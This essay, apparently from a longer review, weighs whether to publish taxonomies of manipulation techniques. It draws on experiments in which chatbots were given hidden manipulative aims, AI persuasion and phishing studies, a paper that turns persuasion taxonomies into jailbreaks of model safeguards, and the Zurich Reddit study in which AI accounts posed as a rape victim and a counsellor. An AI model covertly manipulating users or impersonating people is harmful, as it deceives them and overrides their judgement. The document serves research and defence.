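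Researchers still don't agree on what to call manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who shames a client about his body, and call the technique manipulative. If the client can see what the coach is doing, the shaming is hard to call covert, and it might not count as manipulation under Jones and Bergen's definition. Carroll and colleagues would record a low degree of covertness and then consider their other three concepts. Two auditors who used different definitions could examine the same conversations and report very different rates of manipulation. The strongest argument for cataloguing attacks on machines is that it gives everyone the same words, and that argument is weaker for manipulation at present.

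Jones and Bergen also point out that language models are trained on more instructional text about persuasion techniques than any one person could read. Publishing another list of familiar techniques may therefore add little to what a manipulator can get from a chatbot.

### PUPPET and its study of 1,035 people

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University present PUPPET, a taxonomy built from philosophy, information ethics and moral psychology. They want it to help people audit chatbots that give everyday advice.

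To decide whether a conversation is manipulative, an analyst looks at how well the system hides its aim, which weaknesses it exploits, and how closely it tailors its words to the person. The weaknesses fall into three groups: emotions, social norms, and limits on attention. The analyst then judges whether the influence is wrong, based on whether it serves the user or somebody else, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the resulting action, and who has more power. A conversation can be manipulative without having every feature. The entries stay on the second rung, and the group headings are too broad to show anyone how to manipulate.

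To study manipulation in practice, Shen and colleagues took five hidden aims from earlier lists of AI risks: making users dependent, putting productivity before wellbeing, extracting data, selling things, and shaping what people believe about a subject. They combined these with five areas of life, such as money and health, to produce questions that a person might ask a chatbot. As with the locksmith's grid, combining existing categories lets researchers easily generate new cases.

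The study recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, with an average age of 42. Each chose a question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Someone who asked whether to start investing, for example, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and rated the statement again.

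The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. In four of them, GPT-4o had a hidden aim and instructions about manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful in two of these and beneficial in the other two. The remaining two conditions had no hidden aim. In each of these three pairs, one version of the chatbot used the participant's personal profile and the other did not. Afterwards the researchers told the participants what the chatbot had been trying to do.

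People's ratings moved by an average of nearly 16 points, counting movements in either direction. A smaller repeat with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same average. The median change was close to zero, and some people would move a slider a few points if they rated the same statement twice. The average therefore measures how much ratings varied from one occasion to the next, not how far the hidden aims pushed them.

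Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing ways of detecting manipulation could predict the size of the change. They had GPT-4o score every conversation on nine measures from earlier research. Eight were almost uncorrelated with the change (between −0.05 and 0.04), and the ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.137. So a conversation can change the user's mind without using any tactics that detectors flag, and one with many recognisable tactics can have no effect.

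Four language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the second rating directly. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change. However, the best model's typical error was about 20 points on the scale, only slightly less than the error of about 22 from guessing the average change every time. Giving the models the participant's age, personality scores and other details made no consistent difference.

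The detectors' failure is the more important result for taxonomies. Naming the tactic in a conversation doesn't measure its effect, so an auditor who only counts tactics may pursue the wrong chatbots. A manipulator working through a list can't tell from the names which tactic will succeed either. The study offers only limited support for this, because it deliberately avoided dangerous subjects and measured beliefs immediately after one short conversation. Shen and colleagues did not check whether the changes lasted, and they recorded ratings rather than actions such as handing over money.

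The paper reveals much more than the taxonomy does. An appendix contains the full instructions given to the chatbot in all six conditions, which are usable as written, and the public dataset of conversations includes the manipulative replies. In their ethics statement, the researchers describe how they protected participants and emphasise that they aim to help people detect manipulation, but they do not consider what someone else could do with the instructions.

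### Catalogues built from real campaigns

Other taxonomies start with incidents instead of definitions. DISARM, an open catalogue of disinformation techniques, grew out of AMITT, a project that specialists in security and misinformation began in 2019. They adapted the layout of ATT&CK and worked backwards from known campaigns to the steps behind them. DISARM's users are mainly analysts who investigate such campaigns and want to compare findings.

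DISARM's "Red" half describes what the people behind a campaign do, and its "Blue" half lists possible responses. A technique typically has a number, a name and a short description. Readers can learn most of the method from many of the names alone, such as those for inventing experts or setting up false accounts. DISARM also arranges the techniques by stage, from planning a campaign to assessing its results. This order helps an investigator who has found one step look for the next, and it would help a beginner plan a campaign. Experienced propagandists have less to learn from it, since many of the entries come from their own campaigns.

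Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They separated cases in which people exploited what a model can do, such as imitating a real person, from attacks on the models themselves. Most of the cases took little technical skill. They meant their taxonomy of misuse to be useful to policymakers and to the teams that keep AI products safe. Because each tactic comes from something people had already done, this taxonomy, like DISARM, has a better claim than PUPPET's experiment to describe what manipulators know. It omits unreported incidents, which probably include some of the most successful deceptions.

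The table places the eight catalogues on the ladder of detail. The last column shows what could take a reader beyond the entries themselves.

| Catalogue | What a typical entry contains | Rung | What takes a reader further |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Description of a technique, with its maturity | 2, sometimes 3 | Case studies; planned attack code (rung 4) |
| NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | Description of a class of attack, with defences | 2 for complicated attacks, 3 for simple ones | More than 400 references |
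| Survey of diffusion attacks (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | Outline of a published attack and its results | 2 to 3 | Links to code (rung 4); untried experiments |
| Four concepts (Carroll and colleagues) | A feature of manipulation and ways to measure it | 2 | Research on measurement |
| Map of mechanisms (El-Sayed and colleagues) | A psychological process and the model features behind it | 2 | Research on persuasion |
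| PUPPET (Shen and colleagues) | A feature of manipulation or a type of weakness | 2 | Chatbot instructions (rung 4); manipulative conversations (rung 5) |
| DISARM | Name and short description of a technique | 2, or 3 where the name gives the method | The order of steps in a campaign |
| Marchal and colleagues | A tactic that people have used | 2 | Reports of the incidents |

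## Whether naming manipulation techniques helps manipulators or their targets

Shen and colleagues found with PUPPET that an auditor learns little about the effect of manipulation tactics by counting them. The names may still be useful to people who act on them. Psychologists have taught people to recognise named techniques, and AI researchers have given chatbots named techniques and told them to persuade people. These experiments give a rough idea of what targets and manipulators gain from the names.

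### Teaching people to recognise techniques

Inoculation is modeled on vaccination. Researchers warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened example and explain the trick. They used to do this for one false claim at a time. Teaching people the manipulation technique instead could protect them against claims that nobody has made yet.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique, with harmless and humorous examples. In six randomised trials, nearly 6,500 people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one of similar length. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some using the technique and others covering similar content without it. Each person's score was the difference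 between their ratings of the two kinds of post.

The table gives the results of the first five trials as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging what to trust | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
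| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos improved people's ability to recognize manipulation much more than their decisions about what to share. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who watched the video on false dichotomies would outscore someone who didn't about 68% of the time at spotting the technique, but only about 56% of the time at deciding what to share. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The sixth trial repeated the one on emotional language a year later, and the effects were somewhat larger on all three measures.

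The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, some of the viewers were shown a headline and asked which technique it used. A similar group who had not seen the videos answered the same questions, for a total of 22,632 answers. Viewers did better, by at most four or five more correct answers per hundred people. The effect size (*h* = 0.09, a measure of the difference between two percentages) was just below 0.10, which the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. An effect this small could still be worthwhile for a cheap advertisement with a large audience, but a test within a day can't show how quickly it fades.

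Lessons about manipulation might also make people suspicious of everything. The laboratory score accounts for this by measuring the difference between ratings of posts with and without a manipulation technique, so someone who simply rates every post as more manipulative does not score higher. All the headlines in the YouTube test contained a technique, so it could not show whether viewers had also started to see tricks in honest headlines.

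Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) doubted that people who can recognise manipulation when asked would also do so while scrolling through a feed, where nobody prompts them. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, they tested lessons about emotional language and emotional manipulation and found that the lessons had limited effect. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result with 2,430 people in Britain. They put real misinformation into a simulated feed and found that inoculation reduced engagement with it more than tags marking posts as false did. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, also reported a benefit, though willingness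 to share is only what people say they would do. There is therefore good evidence that people learn to recognise a named technique, but mixed evidence that they behave differently afterwards.

Some inoculation comes close to training manipulators. The review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* describes *Bad News*, a game that teaches six common strategies by having players create misinformation themselves. Players afterwards find misinformation less reliable and less persuasive, but they have also learned the basics of producing it. A determined propagandist would presumably learn little from the game. The game works with only six strategies, and the videos with five, so the benefits of inoculation support publishing common techniques more strongly than publishing an exhaustive list.

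### Giving the techniques to a chatbot

If a list of tactics helps manipulators, a chatbot that has the list should manipulate people more effectively than one that has only the goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, in which 233 people discussed invented financial or emotional dilemmas with one of three chatbots. A neutral chatbot tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

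Giving the chatbot tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. In the emotional dilemmas, 42.3% switched when the chatbot had only a hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. In the financial dilemmas, around 60% switched with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 28.3% or 35.8% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to detect. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the tactics, and people's ratings of the financial options did move somewhat further when the chatbot had them.

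Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The team worked at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. They took eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, from El-Sayed and colleagues' paper and told the model to use them in pursuit of a hidden goal, as a hostile reader of a taxonomy would. A second version of the model had a hidden goal but no cues, and was told not to deceive. A third group of participants read information cards that favoured one side.

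In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% otherwise. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to act. The cues gave a significant advantage in only a few comparisons. They made people more likely to strengthen an existing belief about investments, and more likely to reverse a preference between two health supplements. Since the version not told to use cues was also told to be honest, the comparison should, if anything, have overstated the cues' effect.

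A likely reason is that the models already knew the techniques, as Jones and Bergen's point about training data suggests. If so, the published names add little for someone who manipulates people through a chatbot, because simply telling the model the goal brings out most of what it can do. Someone who writes to victims without a chatbot might gain more. Both experiments also kept the stakes low for ethical reasons, so they don't show which tactics would work on someone whose savings were at risk.

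### Facts, psychology and the difference between opinions and actions

In the largest comparison of persuasion strategies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies such as storytelling or supplying facts and evidence.

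The simplest instruction, which named no strategy, moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points. That was nearly four fifths of the best result of the eight, 10.60 points, which came from telling the model to supply information. The next-best instruction beat the simplest by only 1.37 points. Two well-known psychological methods were also tested. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the person's views at length before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the simplest instruction, so a persuader who picked a method from this list at random could have been less persuasive than one who had never seen it.

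Most of these strategies are ordinary persuasion, so the results are only indirect evidence about manipulation. The successful strategy, telling the model to supply information, also made one version of GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% otherwise. However, telling another model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

This finding is also a problem for inoculation, because none of the five videos prepares people for a chatbot that produces more claims than they can check. Some newer defences don't depend on recognising a technique. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The chatbot used the most effective prompt from Hackenburg's research, so published persuasion instructions helped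 people to test a defence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation helped protect participants. In one experiment, a further group also learned the model's specific motives.

Psychological techniques look more useful when the aim is to make people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 British adults and measured, among other things, whether they signed a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan the action raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from smaller commitments by 20.6. An instruction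 that described all the strategies and let the AI model choose had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

That 7.5-point difference between facts and the combined instruction is the best evidence here that a list of named techniques helps a persuader. It matters for fraud because a fraudster needs the victim to pay, whatever the victim believes. But the second experiment had no group in which the model was told only to be persuasive, so it can't show how much of the advantage depended on the list. The effects were also strongest among people who already supported the cause. The team suspects that the main difficulty outside a paid survey is getting people to talk to the chatbot at all.

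### Showing human persuaders how the machine does it

Giving techniques to a language model tests whether they add to what it already knows. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead gave people the AI's method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first experiment, 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions on British policy by 8.3 points, while ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7. Leading AI models moved opinions more than either group.

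The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 came. For eight hours they used a coaching tool that let them read the AI's instructions, practise against it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at each point. The tool gave them far more detail than any taxonomy offers. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

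The debaters had learned the method but couldn't apply it as quickly as the AI. Even after coaching, they took about 110 seconds to write 59 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Elite debaters are the least likely people to need a manual, so their results are weak evidence about beginners. The gap between the online workers and the debaters suggests that some persuasive skill can be learned, and a novice fraudster might gain more from eight hours with the tool than a world champion did. However, novices with access to a chatbot could skip the training. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, compared with 6.6 points for professional fundraisers.

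The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading protects people from campaigns that need lasting support, but not from scams, which only have to work until the victim pays.

### Phishing

Phishing experiments measure something closer to a real attack. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports on personalised emails sent to 101 volunteers. The share who clicked on a link was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system produced on its own, and 56% when a person helped the system. With so few volunteers, the difference between 54% and 56% could come down to one or two people.

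*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested named techniques more directly, comparing emails written by GPT-4, emails based on a human-made model of persuasion called the V-Triad, and emails that combined the two. Several studies from that time found that AI models needed a person's help to match human experts. By 2024, a fully automated system matched them. As models improve, a fraudster who uses one has less to gain from a guide to persuasion.

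Information about the victim may help a manipulator more than a list of techniques. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to judge AI-written phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail about them, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level of detail raised the odds that participants said they would click by 28%, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers show what they found convincing and are not actual click rates. The researchers let the model choose the persuasion technique, so they did not test whether adding a named tactic would have helped.

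To write a plausible email, a fraudster needs details about the victim, such as who their colleagues are, and a taxonomy of manipulation does not contain such details. A fraudster who has them can already write the email with a language model.

### Techniques turned on the models

A list of techniques for persuading people can also be used against language models. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) used a persuasion taxonomy, based on decades of research in psychology, sociology, communication and marketing, to attack model safeguards. An attacker can easily try every technique on a model, which is much harder to do with people, so naming the techniques may help someone looking for jailbreaks even if it barely helps a fraudster.

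### What the persuasion researchers released

Researchers who compare strategies also have to decide whether to publish the instructions that work. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) published the full text of all eight prompts, with their code and replication materials. Francia and colleagues printed the prompt that generated their phishing emails. Sabour and colleagues acknowledged that someone might exploit their findings, but thought the duty to expose the risk outweighed that possibility.

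For the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues published the AI's instructions, the data needed to reproduce their results, and 24 example conversations. They withheld the rest of the nearly 19,000 conversations under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked. Their reasons were that the conversations often contain personal data and that someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model.

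The 2025 experiments support the second reason. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive, about as much as the instruction to supply information added in the main comparison. With this method, a small model that can run on a laptop roughly matched a version of GPT-4o, though leading commercial models gained much less. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain, so a couple of dozen published examples should help an attacker very little.

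The program needed only records of which conversations had worked, not names for the techniques. An attacker can write "supply lots of facts" from memory, but would have to pay thousands of people to talk to a chatbot to replace the withheld records. Withholding the records therefore keeps more from attackers than withholding the names of the techniques would. It also makes the study harder to check, though others can repeat the main calculations using the published measurements.

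### Comparing a world with the taxonomy to one without it

These experiments gave techniques directly to a chatbot, a debater or a member of the public, so none of them tested the effect of publishing a taxonomy. A published taxonomy has an effect only if people find it, read it and use it, and fraudsters may be more motivated to do so than the people they target.

A better experiment would recruit inexperienced persuaders and let half of them, chosen at random, study a taxonomy. Half of their targets would take a short lesson based on the same taxonomy. The researchers could measure how much the taxonomy helped persuaders against untrained targets, and how much of that advantage the lesson removed. They would also need honest persuaders, to see whether trained targets had begun to reject good advice. Some persuaders should have a chatbot and others should not, since the taxonomy may help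 only those without one.

Even this would leave out how many manipulators and targets ever see the taxonomy. Researchers could look for a change in reported fraud after a taxonomy appears, but fraud also rises and falls for other reasons, and many victims never report it. Many of the techniques were also in textbooks and sales manuals long before any taxonomy listed them, so researchers would struggle to find a period when manipulators didn't have them.

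## Which disclosure norms carry over to manipulation taxonomies

How far disclosure norms carry over to a taxonomy of manipulation depends on the material to be published. Nobody can embargo a sales trick that was in textbooks decades ago, but a taxonomy may also include newer material, such as figures on who falls for a trick or a program that carries it out.

### A known trick, a measured weakness and an automatic tool

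False scarcity means telling shoppers that a product has almost sold out when plenty are in stock. Salespeople have long known the trick, so publishing its name and definition tells few of them anything new. It also gives shoppers and regulators a word for something they may have noticed but couldn't describe precisely in a complaint.

A newly measured weakness of a particular group is more dangerous to publish. Suppose a researcher finds that people widowed in the past year are three times as likely as others to pay a caller who says an offer ends today. The tactic is old, but fraudsters could use the finding to choose whom to call, and many of them could not have run the study themselves. The weakness resembles an unpatched software flaw, except that it can never be fully fixed.

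A tool that applies manipulation techniques automatically may contain no new knowledge, but it lets one person put pressure on thousands of people at once. Its maker can withhold, restrict or withdraw it, so the norms for attack code apply to it with little change.

Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that different parts of an AI paper help different people. The scientific insight matters most to capable people who narrowly failed to reach it themselves, the code to less capable people, and the trained model to those who can't afford the training. A manipulator may likewise lack an idea, a target or the time. "Manipulators already know this" is a good defence of publishing a trick, but it doesn't apply to material that helps them find targets or save time, even when all three appear in the same paper.

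### Someone to notify

Somebody usually controls the product that shows a shopper a false stock warning, even though no vendor can fix the shopper's tendency to believe it. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 shopping websites for manipulative designs and found 22 outside companies supplying messages about other customers' activity. The most popular, Beeketing, had a plug-in that let shops enter fabricated sales. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, temporarily removed it. This is close to an ordinary software repair, since one platform changed what was available to many shops.

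AI developers can play the same part. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models write 1,080 online shop components, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms, and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The share was 68.3% when the instructions listed business goals such as maximising sales, and 52.5% when they mentioned nobody's interests. A shopkeeper who pastes in such code may not intend to deceive anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that when harm is unintended, a key solution is to fix the technology, and here the AI developer is the one who can do that.

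The analogy with software flaws fails when the product's owner profits from the weakness. A software vendor normally wants to fix a flaw, but a shop that fakes its stock numbers doesn't want to stop, and a private warning gives it time to remove the evidence. Whoever discovers the deception should report it to the platform or a consumer regulator instead. Mathur and colleagues consider the false claims they found plainly unlawful in the United States and the European Union, and offer regulators their data and search methods. A regulator can punish a shop, but it may take years to act and can't make shoppers less susceptible to the tactic.

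Sometimes there is nobody to notify, as when a fraudster works by telephone and tells his victims to pay in cash. The best response is then to warn the people he might call, which means publishing at least the warning signs. The people who discover manipulation are also often its victims rather than researchers. Lee suggested a tiered system for AI flaws, with voluntary reports from the public and compulsory ones from organisations, and such a system would suit manipulation even better.

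### Embargoes and repairs

An embargo makes sense if someone will use the time to fix the problem. If a chatbot has learned to make users feel guilty for leaving, its developer can retrain it before the finder publishes, and the usual 90 days may be about right. But nobody is working on a fix for false scarcity in general that publication would disrupt, and each month of delay leaves shoppers without a warning.

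It is harder to decide when to release the figure about widows. An embargo could end when banks have introduced some protection, such as a delay on unusual payments, but they may never do so. A reasonable substitute is a fixed date on which the researcher must either publish or give an outside reviewer a new reason for waiting. This prevents the figure from staying secret forever through neglect, though publishing it on that date may still be unsafe.

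The possible repairs are changing the product, detecting the tactic and teaching people to recognise it. Teaching is the weakest on the evidence so far, because people learn to name a technique much more reliably than they change their behaviour. Changing the product can solve the problem almost completely where a platform can check a claim. For example, a shopping platform could let a shop display a stock warning only if the number came from the shop's inventory.

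Software sometimes detects manipulation better than people do. Mathur and colleagues found 632 low-stock messages on 581 sites. To learn which were false, they revisited sites every four hours for five days and then examined how the changing numbers were produced. They confirmed deception on 17 sites. Sixteen reduced the number on a fixed schedule, and one made up a number each time the page loaded. A shopper who sees the number only once can't tell that it's false. The total may be higher, because the team set aside sites whose numbers never changed.

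Those 581 sites also show why social weaknesses are hard to patch. Some of the unconfirmed warnings were presumably true, so a shopper who has learned to ignore them all will sometimes miss the last pair of shoes in her size. A software patch rarely harms users in a comparable way, so anyone proposing a defense against manipulation should check what honest people would lose by it.

### Grading, credit and gated access

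False scarcity would score zero on the scales used for jailbreaks because everyone already knows the tactic. That score would be right for deciding whether to publish, but wrong for deciding what a regulator should investigate first, since old tricks may cause most of the losses.

A manipulation scale would therefore need a separate grade for harm to the victim. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that sorts the harm from deceptive designs into lost money, lost privacy, and wasted time and attention. Graders could also consider how many people a tactic affects and whether those people can undo the result. They would still struggle to give a single grade to a technique that costs one person the price of a scarf and another her pension. The most practical solution is to grade the technique together with its setting, as Microsoft proposes for jailbreaks.

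The norm of giving credit carries over well to new measurements but badly to new names. No researcher discovered false scarcity, and rewarding people for naming things encourages them to rename old tricks, which makes the vocabulary less useful. Deceptive design research already had so many overlapping lists that Gray and colleagues, whose scheme Chen's team used, merged 11 academic and regulatory sources into one. Merging lists, measuring effects and building detectors deserve more credit than coining terms.

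Gated access works for test conversations, detailed results and tools, as it does for jailbreak artefacts, but the usual check on identity and purpose is weaker. A criminal who wants attack code has to invent a respectable reason, while a marketing department that wants to increase sales can give its real name, a registered office and an apparently lawful purpose. The custodian would have to ask what each applicant will do with the material and set conditions on access based on the answer.

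Access restrictions also exclude the people the techniques are used on. A software user can install a patch without understanding the flaw, but a target has to know something about a trick to recognise it. Someone compiling a taxonomy can avoid most of this problem by restricting the test materials and publishing the warnings.

### False scarcity, one rung at a time

A compiler writing about false scarcity could publish five things, each more detailed than the last.

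1. *The name.*
2. *A definition with warning signs.* The shop claims that goods are running out when they are not. Signs include a stock count that falls on a schedule and the same warning on every product.
3. *Sample scripts*, such as "Only two left at this price!"
4. *The measured effect by type of customer*, for example by age or income.
5. *An automated generator* that writes a message for each visitor and chooses when to show it.

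The fourth item does not fit exactly on the ladder of detail used for software and AI models, because it describes the targets instead of the attack.

The expected-harm inequality needs one addition here, because figures on customers can make each attack worse without equipping any new attackers. Let *d* be the damage done by each equipped attacker after publication, divided by the damage before it. Publication then lowers the expected harm when

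*q* × *d* × (1 − *e* × *u*₁) < *p* × (1 − *e* × *u*₀).

As before, *p* and *q* are the shares of would-be attackers with a usable method before and after publication. *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the shares of shoppers with some protection (a lesson or a browser warning), and *e* is the share of attempts that the protection stops.

All the figures in the table are invented. They describe 1,000 shops willing to fake scarcity and a form of protection that stops 30% of attempts on shoppers who have it. Each row adds one item to those already public in the rows above. One unit of harm is the harm a single shop does to unprotected shoppers at the start.

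| Added to what is public | Shops able to do it | Damage per shop | Shoppers protected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 1.00 | 10% | 873 |
| Name | 900 | 1.00 | 15% | 860 |
| Definition with warning signs | 910 | 1.00 | 40% | 801 |
| Sample scripts | 930 | 1.00 | 42% | 813 |
| Effect by type of customer | 930 | 1.25 | 50% | 988 |
| Generator that tailors messages | 980 | 1.50 | 50% | 1,250 |

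Unlike the details that come before them, the sample scripts would do slightly more harm than good if published. If teachers or browser makers used them well enough to protect 47% of shoppers instead of 42%, publishing them would slightly reduce the harm. For this tactic, the decision to publish hardly matters, because anyone who knows the tactic's name can write the script.

The case for the definition is more robust, because it would still reduce harm if it raised the share of protected shoppers from 15% to only 19%. But shoppers must read it for that to happen. If ten more shops learned the trick and no more shoppers did, the harm would rise to 869.

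Naming a manipulation tactic probably protects fewer people than defining it, because people apply names inconsistently. Chen's four annotators all had backgrounds in interaction design and worked from a published scheme, yet they disagreed a good deal at first and reached good agreement only after clarifying the categories that caused trouble. A regulator needs that sort of detail for two inspectors to reach the same verdict, and a programmer needs it to write a detector.

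The effect of publishing the customer figures depends on how much they help shops target people. Even with half of all shoppers protected, publication does more harm than good once the figures let shops do about 3% more damage. If the researcher gave the figures only to consumer organisations, and those organisations protected the same half of shoppers without helping any shop, the harm would fall to about 790. This is a strong case for restricting access, provided the organisations act on what they receive.

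A plain generator would change very little, because shops can already install one. Of the 17 sites that Mathur and colleagues caught, eight used ready-made code from other companies. One of these suppliers, Boost, advertised its fake customer activity on a page titled "Fake it till you make it". The last row applies to a generator that also adapts each message to the visitor, which gives a small shop the reach and judgement of a large marketing team.

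The results depend most on how many manipulators already know the method. If only 100 of the 1,000 shops had known about false scarcity, and the definition had taught it to another 300, publishing the definition would have raised the harm from 96 to 352. A compiler who has discovered a new trick therefore can't justify publishing it with the reasoning that applies to a widely known one.

### Three positions on what to publish

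The case for publishing everything is stronger than the table suggests, because large sellers may already have the customer figures. Mathur and colleagues found a marketing company, Qubit, offering messages tailored to shoppers' preferences and backgrounds. If sellers do have the figures, keeping such research from the public would preserve their advantage. This argument is weaker for small fraudsters, who have no research department and would be getting the figures for the first time. Full publication also lets other people check the work. Chen and colleagues released all 1,296 components from their two experiments, with their annotations, handbook and prompts, so a reader who doubts the 55.8% can look at the same pages and count again.

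One option is to publish only definitions and warning signs. Supporters can cite the history of dark patterns, a name for deceptive designs. Brignull published a list of eight in 2010. California's privacy act of 2020 defines "dark pattern" and forbids companies to use one to obtain consent, and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a staff report on such designs in 2022. This sequence doesn't prove that the list led to the law or the report, but legislators can hardly ban a practice that nobody has described. With only definitions and warning signs, however, readers can't check claims about how well a tactic works, and developers have no examples on which to test a detector.

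Publishing the definitions but restricting access to the test materials gives developers and researchers examples to work with and keeps tailored tools from casual users. It has the usual drawbacks of restricted access, and here an independent journalist may be turned away while a large retailer is let in.

These positions conflict less than they seem to if the compiler decides about each item separately. Full publication is right for the familiar form of false scarcity. Publishing the full figure about widows would be reckless, but the public could be given the general finding that bereavement raises the risk of being defrauded, and banks the detailed breakdown. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those more freely than the rest. A browser warning about manipulation would be a good candidate. Mathur and colleagues mocked one up, but feared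 that browser makers might be wary of policing what websites display.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of persuasion researchers withholding their results had little to do with dangerous knowledge. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, told members that AI-run accounts had been debating with them for months. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The moderators identified the people behind the accounts as University of Zurich researchers, who admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

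Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes comments on 1,061 posts over four months. Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The AI comments earned a delta 17% of the time, or 18% when the model also had guesses about the person's age, politics and other traits, compared with about 3% for comments by ordinary users. The draft leaves out more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticises the lack of controls for other bots and for the way the forum awards deltas, so the sixfold advantage is uncertain.

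Before the study, the ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its advice was not binding. The university says in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that responsibility lies with the researchers.

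The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it did not have the power to do so, and that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights". The researchers then apologised and, according to the university, voluntarily decided not to publish.

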